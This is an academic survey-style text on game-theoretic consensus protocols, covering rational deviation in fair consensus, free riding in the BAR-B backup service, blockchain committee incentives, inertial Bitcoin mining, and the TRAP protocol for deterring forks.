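Once the players have a leader, they could adopt the leader's value. Afek, Ginzberg and colleagues object in *Distributed Computing Building Blocks for Rational Agents* (2014) that the leader may lie about its input. In their model, a player may start with 0 but prefer the group to decide 1. If such a player becomes leader, it announces 1. This violates validity if everyone started with 0, but lying can't leave the leader worse off if it values a decision of 0 no more than a failure. The objection does not apply to Halpern and Vilaça's model, where the leader's input is the value it wants.

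Afek and colleagues propose a different rule for choosing between 0 and 1. All players reveal their inputs simultaneously, and the group decides 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. A player who does not know one of the other inputs, and thinks it equally likely to be 0 or 1, can't make either decision more likely, because the unknown input makes the number of 1s odd or even with equal probability whatever the player announces.

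The rule is an equilibrium only because players are uncertain about one another's inputs. A player who knew all the other inputs could choose the result. The rule is also unfair in Halpern and Vilaça's sense, since one player holding 1 always prevails over ten holding 0.

If n is even and everyone holds 1, the number of 1s is even and the rule would decide 0, so it needs an exception to satisfy validity. A coalition can exploit this exception. Suppose three of four players want 1 and all three announce 1. The group then decides 1 whether the fourth player holds 0, which makes the number of 1s odd, or holds 1, which triggers the exception. Afek and colleagues tried to prevent this by electing a random leader and counting its input twice.

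Afek, Harel and colleagues (2019) proved in *Consensus in Equilibrium* that this repair resists coalitions of up to n − 2 players but not n − 1. Resisting n − 1 is possible only if n is odd, there are just two values, and each input is equally likely to be either. The proof starts from the requirement that a coalition of n − 1 must not be able to change the odds by announcing different inputs, since it would then announce whichever inputs suited it best. With two values, this requirement and validity together force the odd-or-even rule, but with three or more they contradict each other.

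In all these protocols, the players abort if someone fails to send a message. This threat keeps rational players from staying silent, but it also lets a single crash prevent a decision. Afek and colleagues have a version that restarts without the missing player, using new random numbers. It works for electing a leader, assuming that players want to learn the result. Afek and colleagues say it cannot solve consensus, because the players' inputs are not random and cannot be redrawn.

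### One possible crash rules out an ex post equilibrium

Halpern and Vilaça proved that if even one player may crash, no fair consensus protocol is an ex post equilibrium. In an ex post equilibrium, no player could gain by deviating even if it knew in advance who would crash, when they would crash, and what value each player held.

To prove this, suppose that Player 1 holds 1, all the others hold 0, and only Player 1 may crash.

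1. If Player 1 does not crash, fairness requires the group to decide 1 with probability at least 1/n. The same is true if Player 1 crashes after everyone has decided.
2. If Player 1 crashes before sending anything, the others can't tell whether it held 0 or 1. If it held 0, validity would require them to decide 0, so they always decide 0.
3. Now let Player 1 crash a little later each time, so that it sends one more message before it stops. At some point, a single extra message must change the chance of deciding 1 from zero to something positive. Call the player who receives this message j.
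4. Suppose Player 1 crashes just after sending that message. If j follows the protocol, the group may decide 1. If j pretends that the message never arrived, the others see exactly what they would have seen if Player 1 had crashed one message earlier, so the group always decides 0. Since j holds 0, it gains by lying.

Despite j's lie, all the remaining players agree on 0, which some of them held from the start, so consensus still holds. This is consistent with classical fault tolerance, since synchronous protocols can withstand a crash and a lie at the same time, and a rational player who deviates is no worse than a faulty one. The classical conditions do not specify which of the players' values should be chosen, so j can bias the decision without violating them.

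The lie is safe only because Player 1 crashes at that exact moment. If Player 1 keeps running, its later messages may expose j, and the others may abort. If j does not know about the crash in advance, it has to weigh the chance that the lie works against the risk of no consensus. Halpern and Vilaça therefore assume that the players know how likely each combination of crashes and inputs is, and require only that no player gains on average by deviating.

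### A simple lottery that players can bias

Even this weaker requirement is hard to meet. Halpern and Vilaça begin with a simple protocol that tolerates up to f crashes. In round 1, each player sends everyone its value and a set of random numbers, one for each possible number of missing players. In rounds 2 to f + 1, the players forward everything new they have received. They then add up the random numbers that match the number of missing players, use the total to pick one of the players they have heard from, and adopt that player's value. If a player finds contradictory messages or more than f players missing, it decides ⊥, which rules out consensus.

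Suppose there are ten players, and Player 1 holds 1 while the others hold 0. Player 2 crashes in round 1 after sending its value only to Player 1. If Player 1 forwards that value, ten values enter the draw and Player 1 wins with probability 1/10. If Player 1 instead pretends to crash, no other player receives Player 2's value. Player 1's value is still in the draw because everyone received it in round 1, so its chance of winning rises to 1/9.

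Player 1 does not know whether Player 2 has crashed, so pretending is a gamble. It backfires if f other players really do crash, since the survivors then abort. Let p be the probability that the pretence helps and q the probability that it backfires. The expected gain is at least

(β₀ − β₁)(1/(n − 1) − 1/n)p − (β₀ − β₂)q.

With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, p = 0.01 and q = 0.000001, the gain from pretending is 0.5 × (1/90) × 0.01 − 0.000001, or about 0.000055. A rational player will pretend even for a gain this small. With these utilities and ten players, pretending is worthwhile whenever it is more than 180 times as likely to help as to backfire. Designing the protocol to tolerate more crashes makes the problem worse, because enough crashes to expose the pretence become less likely.

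### The repaired protocol

Player 1 loses nothing by disappearing from the simple protocol, because its value stays in the draw. In Halpern and Vilaça's repaired version, a player who disappears too early is left out of the draw. Every round, each player sends the others a status report listing which players it believes are still running, which it believes have crashed, and the round in which each crashed. A round seems clean if the reports show no new crashes in it. Only players who were still running in the first round that seems clean take part in the draw.

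At most f players crash and there are f + 1 rounds, so at least one round has no crash. In that round, every remaining player's report reaches everyone, so the survivors all have the same information about the earlier rounds. They therefore agree on which round first seems clean and on who is in the draw.

If Player 1 tries the same trick, the others notice that Player 2 was missing in round 1 and Player 1 in round 2. Neither round seems clean, so Player 1 is excluded from the draw. If it had followed the protocol and nobody else had crashed, round 2 would have seemed clean and Player 1 would have had a 1/9 chance of winning.

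The random numbers in the simple protocol are also visible from the start, so a player may work out who will win while it can still change the result. In the repaired version, each player hides its numbers by secret sharing, giving every other player one point on a random line for each number. Two points are enough to recover a number, but the players don't exchange their points until round f + 1.

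A player might also lie about others, such as by claiming that a crashed player is still running. To prevent this, the players attach random numbers to their messages as proof of receipt. Suppose Player 3 sends Player 2 the number 7 in round 1, and Player 2 includes it in its round 2 message to Player 1. If Player 1 tells Player 3 in round 3 that it heard from Player 2, it must quote the 7, which Player 3 can check because it sent the number. If Player 2 crashed before sending its message, Player 1 would have to guess the number to claim that the message arrived.

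The numbers range from 0 to n − 1, so a guess is right with probability 1/n. A wrong guess that reaches a surviving player makes that player decide ⊥. With ten players, lying in such a case is worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Obeying is worth at least 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, because an obedient player has at least a one-in-ten chance of winning the draw and otherwise still gets consensus. The protocol therefore needs no cryptographic assumptions.

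Halpern and Vilaça proved that the protocol solves fair consensus if f + 1 < n, so ten players can tolerate eight crashes. At least two players must survive because it takes two points to recover a number. To show that the protocol is also an equilibrium, they need two assumptions about crashes.

### What players must believe about crashes

One assumption, called uniformity, is that no player is more likely to crash than any other. This is reasonable for identical computers but not if one machine is known to be unreliable. Crashes may still be correlated, as long as any two groups of the same size are equally likely to crash together.

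The other assumption, called reachability, is that the players rarely depend on a single player to pass on important news. Suppose Player 2 crashes in round 1 after reaching everyone except Player 1. Only Player 1 knows that round 1 was not clean. If Player 1 pretends to crash before reporting this, round 1 seems clean to the others, and both players' values stay in the draw. If both hold 1 and the other eight players hold 0, the chance of deciding 1 is 2/10. It would have been only 1/9 if Player 1 had reported the crash and nobody else had crashed.

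Let M be the number of players not known to have crashed. Under reachability, the chance that a piece of news gets lost without Player 1's help is at most 1/(2M). Player 1 can profit from pretending to crash only if one of two kinds of news gets lost, so the trick works with probability at most 1/M.

This limit is just low enough that Player 1 gains nothing by pretending to crash. Suppose M is 10 and nobody else holds Player 1's value. If Player 1 obeys, its value wins 10% of the time. If it pretends to crash, the trick works at most 10% of the time, and whenever the trick fails, Player 1 is out of the draw. So even if its value always won when the trick worked, it would win at most 10% of the time.

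Halpern and Vilaça say that a small variant of the protocol also resists coalitions but do not give the proof. Reachability is harder to justify for a coalition, since several players can suppress the same news. If eight of ten players collude, a message from one outsider has only one other outsider to reach. Halpern and Vilaça consider the reachability assumption appropriate only if the colluders and the crashed players together are a small part of the group.

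Zhang, Shen and Zhao (2022), in *Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures*, extend the approach to players who may, without crashing, lose some of the messages they send or receive. If Player 1 hears nothing from Player 2, either may be at fault. Without determining which, Player 1 permanently stops exchanging messages with Player 2. A player withdraws after losing contact with more than t others, where t is the maximum number of faulty players. At least one of those others must be sound, so the withdrawing player must be at fault. The protocol takes t + 4 rounds and is an equilibrium if n > 2t + 1 and the players do not know the pattern of failures or one another's preferences. Ten players can then tolerate four faulty ones, compared with eight if faulty players can only crash.

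### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The repaired protocol depends on the threat of ⊥, which also hurts the player who carries it out. Halpern and Vilaça make the threat credible by turning the protocol into a sequential equilibrium, in which a player who detects a deviation believes that the deviator has already decided ⊥.

Ordinary probability does not define beliefs after an event with probability zero. The usual solution is to assume that players make mistakes with a small probability, then let that probability shrink to zero. Halpern and Vilaça suppose that a player who has not yet decided makes a mistake with probability 1/M, where M is now a large number, and that all but a fraction 1/M of these mistakes include deciding ⊥. If M is 1,000, a player who sees someone deviate is 99.9% sure that the deviator has also decided ⊥. As M grows, this belief approaches certainty.

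A player who has itself deviated can't hold this belief, because it knows whether it decided ⊥. Halpern and Vilaça therefore add a rule that a deviator who thinks nobody has noticed continues in whatever way is most likely to keep the deviation hidden. With this rule, the protocol is a sequential equilibrium under the same conditions as before.

The definition allows any pattern of mistakes, so the result shows that some belief supports the threat, not that real players would hold it.

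### Colluders who will not risk consensus

Bei and colleagues need no assumptions about how likely crashes are, because they consider only deviations that preserve consensus under every pattern of crashes. They give a deterministic protocol that resists two colluders and a randomised one that resists n − 1 colluders. Both tolerate up to n − 1 crashes.

In the deterministic protocol, the players keep a record of every message that could have been sent so far, classifying each as sent, not sent, unknowable or still uncertain. They use this record to work out who the current dictator is and adopt that player's favourite value. They also check the record for contradictions and impose a punishment if they find any.

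The results require all the colluders to have the same favourite value. Otherwise, no protocol could prevent a dictator from adopting a partner's favourite instead of its own. The results also depend on when the colluders can talk. Bei and colleagues prove that when one player may crash, no protocol, even a randomised one, can resist two colluders who can exchange messages privately after each round.

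## Free riding in a replicated service

The protocols for fair consensus make one decision and assume that sending messages does not lower a player's utility. A replicated service has to make a new decision for every command, and the work of voting, storing and checking adds up. Players are now tempted mainly to skip this work and rely on the others to keep the service running.

Martin and colleagues designed their cooperative backup service, BAR-B, with this temptation in mind. It has three layers. The bottom layer is a replicated state machine, which behaves like one reliable computer even though any of the players running it may be selfish or faulty. The middle layer assigns jobs to particular players, because having everyone do everything would be wasteful. If each of 100 members kept a copy of every backup, 100 MB of data would take up 10 GB. The top layer is the backup application,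 which defines what counts as a correct answer and punishes players who give a wrong one.

Signed messages can expose a player who promises to store a file and later returns the wrong data, but not one who stays silent. They also cannot expose a player who sends a message that the protocol allows only in other circumstances, such as a false claim that another player was late. The bottom layer has to make both silence and such messages unprofitable.

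### Why the service needs an extra player

The bottom layer adapts a replication protocol by Castro and Liskov, which needs n ≥ 3f + 1. In the adapted version, the players take turns as sender, and each proposes its own commands because a rational sender has no reason to propose anybody else's.

Martin and colleagues also replace consensus with a broadcast, which can only result in either the sender's command or a default value that marks the sender as late. If the sender is slow, the other players vote to put a new leader in charge of finishing the broadcast. This leader cannot propose a command of its own, whereas under ordinary consensus it could, and might hold up progress to get that command accepted.

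The other players want the broadcast to finish so that their own turns come, but the sender may still prefer to delay it rather than accept the default. The protocol therefore excludes the sender from the steps that complete the broadcast. The other n − 1 players must complete it with up to f Byzantine players among them, which requires n − 1 to be at least 3f + 1. As a result, the service tolerates at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine players, and it needs five players instead of four to tolerate one.

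### Duties that are cheap to check and costly to skip

Each player keeps a queue for every other player, containing the messages it plans to send and gaps for the messages it expects to receive. It sends nothing beyond a gap until it receives a message of the right kind to fill it. Checking on another player therefore takes almost no effort, and no third party has to decide who is telling the truth.

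Losing one neighbour is dangerous because a sender needs replies from n − f − 1 of the other players. With five players and f = 1, it needs replies from three of the other four. If the sender has skipped a message to one of them, that player ignores the sender. If the Byzantine player also ignores the sender, only two players are left to reply, and the sender can no longer get its commands accepted.

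A player might also send a message that uses fewer resources than the one it is supposed to send. For example, it could save bandwidth by reporting that the sender was late instead of repeating the sender's long command. Martin and colleagues make the lateness report as long as the longest possible command, so the lie saves no bandwidth. Clement and colleagues turned this into a general rule that the correct message must use the fewest resources of any message the recipient would accept. Silence therefore can't be an acceptable alternative to sending a message, because it uses no resources and a rational player would always choose it. Players who delay or rush their votes to replace a leader must send extra messages, much like the penance in Just TRB.

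Players can free ride even on resending lost messages. In an ordinary two-way connection, each reply also confirms that the previous message arrived. If a reply goes missing, the player who sent it can save effort by waiting for the other to repeat the earlier message. But the other player can wait too, and then neither resends. Martin and colleagues solve this with separate one-way channels, where only the sender is responsible for resending. Each confirmation must include a short fingerprint of the message, so a player can't confirm something it never received.

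The proof that obeying is an equilibrium assumes that players value the service far more than the resources they put into it, so they refuse any increase in the risk of losing it. The assumption matters because skipping one neighbour does harm only if the Byzantine players do the same. A student with few files to back up might accept that risk.

### A witness that everyone trusts

The middle layer settles disputes over ignored requests by using the state machine as a witness. Player A submits its request for Player B to the state machine as a command, so every player has a record of it. B must submit its answer the same way before a deadline, or everyone will know that it failed to answer.

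Sending whole files through the state machine would use a lot of bandwidth, since every player would receive them. A therefore submits only a short summary of its request and then deals with B directly. If B does not cooperate, A sends the full request through the witness, and B has to answer there, which uses more of B's resources. The threat is credible because A has a limited number of slots for open requests and can't reuse this one until it reports B's answer or sends the full request. For a 2 MB file, the shortcut reduced storage time by 40% and traffic by a factor of five.

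The witness also enforces tasks that no individual player has a reason to start, such as auditing other players' storage records. At regular intervals, each player must submit either evidence of misbehaviour or a statement that it has none. Sending the statement takes at least as much effort as sending the evidence, so a player can't save effort by withholding evidence.

### What the backup system measured

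BAR-B splits a file into encrypted pieces and stores them with different players, who sign receipts. In one configuration, any seven of ten pieces are enough to restore the file. When the owner asks for a piece, the player storing it must return it, show that the 30-day storage period has expired, or show that the owner has since replaced the piece. A player recovering from a disk failure may ask for more time. Any other answer is proof of misbehaviour, and the other players expel the offender.

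On a system of 11 machines, storing 100 MB took 219 seconds and retrieving it took 90 seconds. Recovering everything after a disk failure took just under six minutes. These speeds are acceptable for backups, but the state machine was slow. A single broadcast took up to 60 milliseconds with five players and about 175 with 23. Castro and Liskov's protocol took 15 milliseconds on less powerful machines. Martin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to digital signatures, which third parties can check but which take longer to compute than the older protocol's codes.

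The machines in these experiments followed the protocol, except in one test with a deliberately slow sender. The measurements therefore show how much the incentives slow the system down, but the claim that selfish people would respond to those incentives depends on the proof.

### When nobody can see who checked

The queues in BAR-B detect missing messages, but members of a blockchain committee also have to check that each proposed block is valid, and a vote looks the same whether or not the member checked. Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2020), in *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains*, analyse the choices this creates in the committee game introduced earlier.

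The players take turns proposing, starting with Player 1, until a block gets ν votes. Let c_check be the cost of checking a block, c_send the cost of voting, R the reward for having voted for the accepted block, and κ each rational player's loss if that block is invalid. The model assumes that

κ > R > c_check > c_send.

If the number of Byzantine players, t, is at least ν, they can get their invalid blocks accepted without any help. Checking can't prevent this, so rational players have no reason to check, but they can still earn R by voting. If there are also enough rational players to get valid blocks accepted, voting for every block is an equilibrium for them. The committee then accepts the first block, whether or not it is valid.

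If t is below ν, several equilibria can exist. One example is a committee of six with one Byzantine player, where ν = 3, c_send = 1, c_check = 2, R = 5 and κ = 30. Each rational player knows its own type and thinks each of the other five is equally likely to be the Byzantine player. The last column gives the average payoff of a rational player in seats 2 to 5.

| Equilibrium | What rational players do | Blocks accepted | Payoff |
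|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody checks or votes | None | 0 |
| Blind voting | Everybody votes, nobody checks | The first, valid or not | −2 |
| Checking | Players 2 to 5 check, Player 6 votes blindly | Only valid ones | 2 |

Silence is an equilibrium because a single vote is not enough to get a valid block accepted, as in the earlier committee of ten.

Blind voting is even worse for the players. Each voter earns 5 − 1 = 4, but one time in five Player 1 is Byzantine and everyone loses 30, so the average payoff is 4 − 6 = −2. Yet no player can improve its payoff alone, because the block will be accepted whatever a single player does. A player that abstains loses the reward and averages −6.

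### Why some players check

In the checking equilibrium, an invalid first block gets two of the three votes it needs, one from the Byzantine Player 1 and one from Player 6. If Player 3, say, also voted without checking, the block would get its third vote and everyone would lose 30. Player 3's payoff would fall from 2 to −2. With these costs and probabilities, checking is worthwhile if κ is more than 10.

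If the first block fails, everyone can infer that Player 1 was the Byzantine player, because the committee would have accepted a valid block. Player 2 must therefore be rational, so the others vote for its block without checking it. A player who checked the first block still gets a payoff of 5 − 1 − 2 = 2.

Player 6 gets 3.8 on average because it never pays for a check. The others would like to trade places with it, but the committee can afford only one blind voter. In general, it can afford ν − t − 1 of them, so raising the threshold allows more free riding without letting invalid blocks through. (The published strategy also has rational proposers pay to check their own blocks. They have no reason to do so, and the example leaves this out.)

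A vote is less often decisive in a larger committee. In the earlier committee of ten, with three Byzantine players and ν = 6, Members 9 and 10 vote blindly. When the first proposer is Byzantine and another Byzantine player holds seat 9 or 10, the invalid block gets fewer votes, and one more careless vote will not get it accepted. A checker's vote is therefore decisive in only 15 of 28 equally likely arrangements. The loss from an invalid block must be larger to make up for this.

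The theory doesn't explain how players would settle on the checking equilibrium rather than the other two. It also assumes that Byzantine players always propose invalid blocks and vote only for those. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues conjecture that this is the most harmful strategy.

### Leaders who leave players out

Coordination can fail even if checking and voting are free. *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers* (Halaburda, He and Li, 2022) studies rational players who assume the worst about Byzantine ones. A randomly chosen leader sends a signed message to any number of the others, who may forward it. Each player who has received at least one copy then decides whether to commit (add the message to its own ledger). A player who commits gains R if all the rational players commit, and loses c if any substantial number of them do not. A player who doesn't commit gets 0.

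It is always an equilibrium for nobody to commit. If R is large enough compared with c, there are also equilibria in which a rational leader achieves consensus. The leader sends its message to everyone in some of these equilibria and withholds it from randomly chosen players in others.

Withholding helps because it changes what players infer from a missing message. If rational leaders always send to everyone, a player who hears nothing from the leader concludes that the leader is Byzantine. The player will then almost never commit, because a Byzantine leader may have arranged for the others to receive too few copies. If players know that rational leaders leave some of them out, hearing nothing is no longer suspicious, and they can decide whether to commit based on the number of forwarded copies.

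Suppose there are 120 players, 30 of them Byzantine, and R = c = 1. A rational leader sends the message to each player with probability one half, and every rational player who receives it forwards it to everyone. The model treats the group as large enough for random choices to average out exactly, so 45 rational players forward the message, and up to 15 Byzantine players may too. Each player therefore expects between 45 and 60 copies and commits only if the number received is in this range.

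A player who also heard from the leader directly reasons as follows. A rational leader would have contacted it half the time, but a Byzantine leader might always do so. In the worst case, the probability that the leader is rational is

(90 × 0.5) / (90 × 0.5 + 30) = 0.6.

Committing is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the player commits. The calculation is the same for a player the leader left out.

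Now suppose the network loses one message in ten and the leader sends to everyone. A tenth of the players hear nothing from the leader. For them, the probability that the leader is rational may be as low as 9/(9 + 30), or about 23%. Committing would be worth −0.54, so they refuse, and consensus fails for everybody. To avoid this, the leader must make sure its message directly reaches between one third and two thirds of the players. If the network loses messages only when it is congested, and players can't tell when that is, even a small chance of congestion can prevent consensus.

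These results depend on requiring nearly every rational player to commit at the first attempt. Practical protocols usually need only a quorum to commit, and they let a new leader try again if an attempt fails.

Penalties also work differently in the two models. In the committee game, κ falls on all rational players if the committee accepts an invalid block, so a larger κ gives them more reason to check. In Halaburda and colleagues' model, c falls only on players who commit, so a player can avoid it by doing nothing. If c is too large, the only equilibrium left is the one in which nobody commits.

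### Replication without honest players

BAR-B does not need honest players, but it assumes that rational players follow the protocol when they have nothing to gain by deviating. *Achieving State Machine Replication without Honest Players* (McMenamin, Daza and Pontecorvi, 2020) drops this assumption. In its model, every player is either Byzantine or interested only in its stake, the tokens that determine its share of the votes. A rational player with several equally good strategies picks one at random.

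They prove that a protocol achieves state machine replication in this setting if and only if it meets two conditions. Following the protocol must give a rational player strictly more stake, on average and in the long run, than any other strategy. The Byzantine players' share of the stake must also never grow, except with negligible probability. Otherwise, Byzantine players who start just below the protocol's limit could earn enough stake to exceed it.

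Their own protocol, Tenderstake, modifies Tendermint, which the Cosmos blockchain network uses. It requires the Byzantine players to start with less than one third of the stake and adds several rules:

- Every vote must include proof that the player was entitled to cast it, such as the earlier votes that led to this step.
- A player who sends an invalid message loses its entire stake once another player proves the offence.
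- Each player's reward per block stays constant, even if its share of the stake grows.

Constant rewards limit what a player can gain by cheating. McMenamin and colleagues show that a player can gain less than two block rewards by sending an invalid message. A player with a stake of 1,000 that earns 1 per block would therefore risk its stake and all its future rewards for a gain of less than 2. If rewards grew with the player's share, an early gain would increase every later reward, and this limit would not hold. The rules also keep the Byzantine share from growing, because nobody can produce valid evidence against a player who obeys them.

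Tenderstake pays all players for each block, including those who did not vote for it. Paying only the voters, as in the committee game, requires somebody to record who voted, and a selfish proposer might leave some names out. Players still have a reason to vote, because their votes help complete blocks sooner, which brings rewards sooner.

This incentive is sufficient only because the model ignores the cost of voting and checking. A player who votes for an invalid block would lose its stake, but the model assumes that each rational player believes all the others are rational and so never expects to see an invalid block. If checking had even a tiny cost, such a player would vote without checking. McMenamin and colleagues make this assumption because they think a player who feared an attack would follow the protocol anyway to protect the system. In Halaburda and colleagues' model, however,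 fear of Byzantine players stops rational players from committing.

### Mining and inertia

In Bitcoin, players called miners compete to add blocks to a chain instead of voting in a committee. Each miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of the total computing power. The standard rule is to extend the longest chain and publish new blocks immediately. Eyal and Sirer showed that a miner can do better by keeping its blocks secret and releasing them later, so that other miners' blocks drop out of the longest chain. If miners choose at random between chains of equal length, this strategy, called "selfish mining", is profitable for anyone with more than a quarter of the power.

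Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, proved that a different rule, inertial mining, is an equilibrium if every miner has less than half the power. Miners keep working on their current branch unless a rival branch becomes at least I blocks longer, for a sufficiently large I. If everyone follows the rule, there is only one branch, and each miner's share of the blocks equals its share of the power, as Bitcoin's designer intended.

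A selfish miner now has to get I blocks ahead to displace other miners' blocks. If I is 10, a miner with 40% of the power who starts a rival branch at the same length as the main one has a 1.7% chance of ever getting that far ahead. With 45% of the power, the chance is 13%, so I must be larger when the biggest miner has close to half the power.

The proof has to rule out every other deviation as well. It does so by weighing the blocks a deviating miner keeps against the blocks it destroys. Let α be the deviator's share of the power. For the block found in each period, let k be the number of other miners' blocks that it knocks out of the longest chain. Let ℓ be 1 if the deviator found the block and it stays in the longest chain, and 0 otherwise. The block's impact is

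αk + (1 − α)ℓ.

A miner who obeys finds a block with probability α and always keeps it, so the average impact is α(1 − α). The main step of the proof shows that no strategy can achieve a higher average in the long run. Suppose that over T periods the deviator keeps L blocks and knocks out K. Then, apart from terms that become negligible,

αK + (1 − α)L ≤ α(1 − α)T.

The other miners find about (1 − α)T blocks and keep O = (1 − α)T − K of them. Substituting this gives (1 − α)L ≤ αO, so the deviator's share of the longest chain, L/(L + O), is at most α, which is the share it would get by following the protocol.

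Like the committee game, this game also has worse equilibria. In one, each miner works only on its own chain. The largest miner's chain eventually outgrows all the others, and no miner can gain by changing strategy alone. In every equilibrium, a miner with more than half the mining power ends up with practically all the blocks.

The model has no Byzantine miners. Every miner wants the largest possible share of the blocks, and everybody sees a published block before the next period starts. The theorem also covers only one miner deviating at a time, so it does not apply to two miners with 30% each who act together.

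Network outages are another problem, because inertia makes accidental forks last longer. Suppose an outage splits the miners into two equal groups with branches of equal length. Once the connection returns, each group stays on its branch until one branch is I blocks ahead. With I = 10, this takes 100 blocks on average, or about 17 hours at Bitcoin's rate of one block every ten minutes. Mueller-Frank and colleagues suggest settling forks of a single block at random instead, and they believe their proof would still apply.

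## Players who profit from a fork

An outage can fork a ledger by accident, but players may also fork one on purpose to spend the same money twice. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli cite two such attacks from 2020, which took about $70,000 from Bitcoin Gold and $5.6 million from Ethereum Classic. Both were mining networks, where the attackers needed most of the computing power. In a committee that votes on blocks, slightly more than a third of the members can fork the ledger.

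These rational players don't mind sending messages or checking blocks. They prefer a decision to no decision, but they like a fork best because they profit from it.

### Proof that a player voted twice

After a fork, honest players can identify the culprits using the same argument about overlapping quorums that explains the one-third limit. With 100 players, a protocol that tolerates f = 33 faulty ones has a quorum of 67. If two honest players decide differently, each can show 67 signed votes for their value. At least 2 × 67 − 100 = 34 players must have signed votes for both values, which no honest player does, so those players are culprits. *Basilic* (2022) proves a general version for a protocol with n players that needs h votes to decide. After a fork, all honest players eventually identify at least 2h − n culprits. Protocols with this kind of guarantee are called accountable.

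In practical protocols, players vote in several rounds, and an honest player may change its vote from one round to the next. The rules must therefore specify which pairs of messages prove fraud. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) lists the pairs that Ethereum punishes: two blocks proposed for the same time slot, votes for two different blocks in the same slot, and two checkpoint votes, one of which spans the other. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) gives a general test. A set of messages proves a player's guilt if honest players could never receive it when that player follows the protocol.

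An accountable protocol can't convict a player for staying silent. The honest players also don't automatically agree on a list of culprits, as *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* points out. One may have proofs against 34 players while another already has proofs against 40. If they forward every proof, they all eventually have the same evidence, but nobody can tell when the last proof has arrived.

### Why a deposit may not be enough

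A proof of fraud deters a rational player only if it leads to a penalty. Many blockchains therefore require each player to lock up a deposit. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes slashing, the procedure for taking this deposit, in three steps: someone produces evidence, the others check it, and the ledger confiscates some or all of the deposit. The ledger must also record which offences it has already punished, or someone could present the same evidence again in a different form.

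*STAKESURE* (2024) considers an outsider who tries to bribe a third of the players. A player who refuses always keeps its deposit, but one who accepts loses it if the attack fails, so the bribes have to cover that risk.

Attackers may also lose money because an attack destroys confidence in the currency. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) distinguishes this loss from slashing, which can make an attack expensive without a collapse in the currency's price. A collapse hurts honest holders as much as attackers. The paper measures attackers' losses by comparing the value of their resources just before and after the attack. This measure leaves out what they earn elsewhere, for example by double spending, but a rational player will count those earnings too.

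Suppose a fork would bring in $10 million. If 40 rational players split the money equally, each would get $250,000, and a deposit of more than that from each player would deter them if the honest players could still seize it afterwards. But a coalition might contain only two rational players, along with many Byzantine ones who give up their share. The two would then get $5 million each. To deter them, each player in a network of 100 would have to deposit more than $5 million, for a total of more than $500 million.

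It may also be too late to seize anything. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli retell the story of the Byzantine generals with an Ottoman army and a general who takes a bribe. The others eventually trace the fraud to him, but by then he is in Constantinople with the money.

### Paying a conspirator to talk

TRAP, the protocol that Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli proposed in 2022, rewards a conspirator who exposes the plot before it succeeds. A conspirator who accepts this offer is called a baiter and goes along with the plot long enough to collect evidence.

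To leave time for this, TRAP splits consensus into two stages. In the first, an accountable protocol produces a predecision, which the players don't act on yet. The second either confirms the predecision or reveals the fraud.

Take 100 players, of whom 40 are rational, 8 are Byzantine and 52 are honest. The quorum is 67. An attack would go as follows:

1. **Predecision.** Network delays separate the honest players into two groups of 26. The 48 conspirators vote for A in their messages to one group and for B in their messages to the other. Each group counts 26 + 48 = 74 votes, so one predecides A and the other predecides B.
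2. **Encrypted commitment.** Every player broadcasts an encrypted message. An ordinary player encrypts a short fingerprint of its predecision, but a baiter encrypts proofs of fraud. Nobody else can tell which it is. Each player then broadcasts a list of the first 67 encrypted messages it received.
3. **Reveal.** The players publish their keys. A player who finds 67 fingerprints that match its own predecision makes that decision final. If valid proofs of fraud come to light instead, the players move on to the next step.
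4. **Choice of winner.** The players exclude everyone whom the proofs expose. The rest run another round of consensus and draw one baiter at random.
5. **Punishment.** The winner gets the reward, and the other exposed conspirators lose their deposits. The players settle on A or B by a fixed rule, or merge the two if the application allows it.

To complete the fork, the conspirators need 67 matching fingerprints in both groups. If seven of them bait, 41 remain, and each group can still reach 26 + 41 = 67. If eight bait, each group gets only 66, and neither can finish. In general, the number of baiters m must satisfy

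m > (k + t − n)/2 + f.

Here the right-hand side is −26 + 33 = 7, so eight baiters stop the fork and seven do not.

The baiters also need time to collect their evidence, so they hold back their encrypted messages at first. If there are at least eight baiters, neither group can finish without them. Once the baiters receive votes from both groups, they have the conflicting signatures they need.

The encryption protects baiters from Byzantine players, who could otherwise threaten to expose the plot too, and compete for the reward, as soon as a rational player exposed it. In TRAP, a player can win only if at least f + 1 of the lists from the second step include its commitment. A baiter waits for enough of these lists before publishing its key, when it is too late for anyone else to qualify. A conspirator also can't prepare for both outcomes, because a message containing proofs of fraud doesn't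 count towards the fork.

### Setting the reward and the deposit

Let G be the total gain from a fork, R the reward and L each player's deposit. TRAP assumes that the k rational players divide G equally, so each gets G/k. If m players bait, each has one chance in m of winning R, and otherwise loses L. A player who expects m − 1 others to bait will therefore do so too if

R/m − (m − 1)L/m > G/k.

The reward should not cost honest players anything. A fork exposes at least f + 1 conspirators, and all but the winner lose their deposits, so the protocol collects at least fL. TRAP sets R = fL. Baiting then pays more than forking if

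L > mG / [k(f − m + 1)].

In the example, L must be more than 8G/(40 × 26), or about 0.77% of G. Suppose G is $10 million and L is $100,000, which makes the reward $3.3 million. With eight baiters, each expects $412,500 − $87,500 = $325,000, compared with $250,000 from the fork.

This comparison leaves out that the other players might not want to share the money with seven who have already betrayed the coalition. In that case, the remaining 33 rational players would get about $303,000 each, and the deposit would have to exceed 0.93% of G instead of 0.77%. A deposit of $100,000 would still be enough.

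Because the reward is no larger than the seized deposits, a group of rational players can't make money by staging a fork and then exposing its own members. If Byzantine players join in and lose their deposits too, rational players may profit by starting a fork and baiting, but the honest players still reach agreement.

A designer usually won't know how many conspirators are rational. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli base the deposit on a coalition of one rational player and f Byzantine ones, so L must be more than G/f. With 100 players, that is 3.03% of G. If G is $10 million, the deposit is about $303,000, compared with the $5 million needed without baiting.

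### The bound, and an example outside it

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove their result for

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

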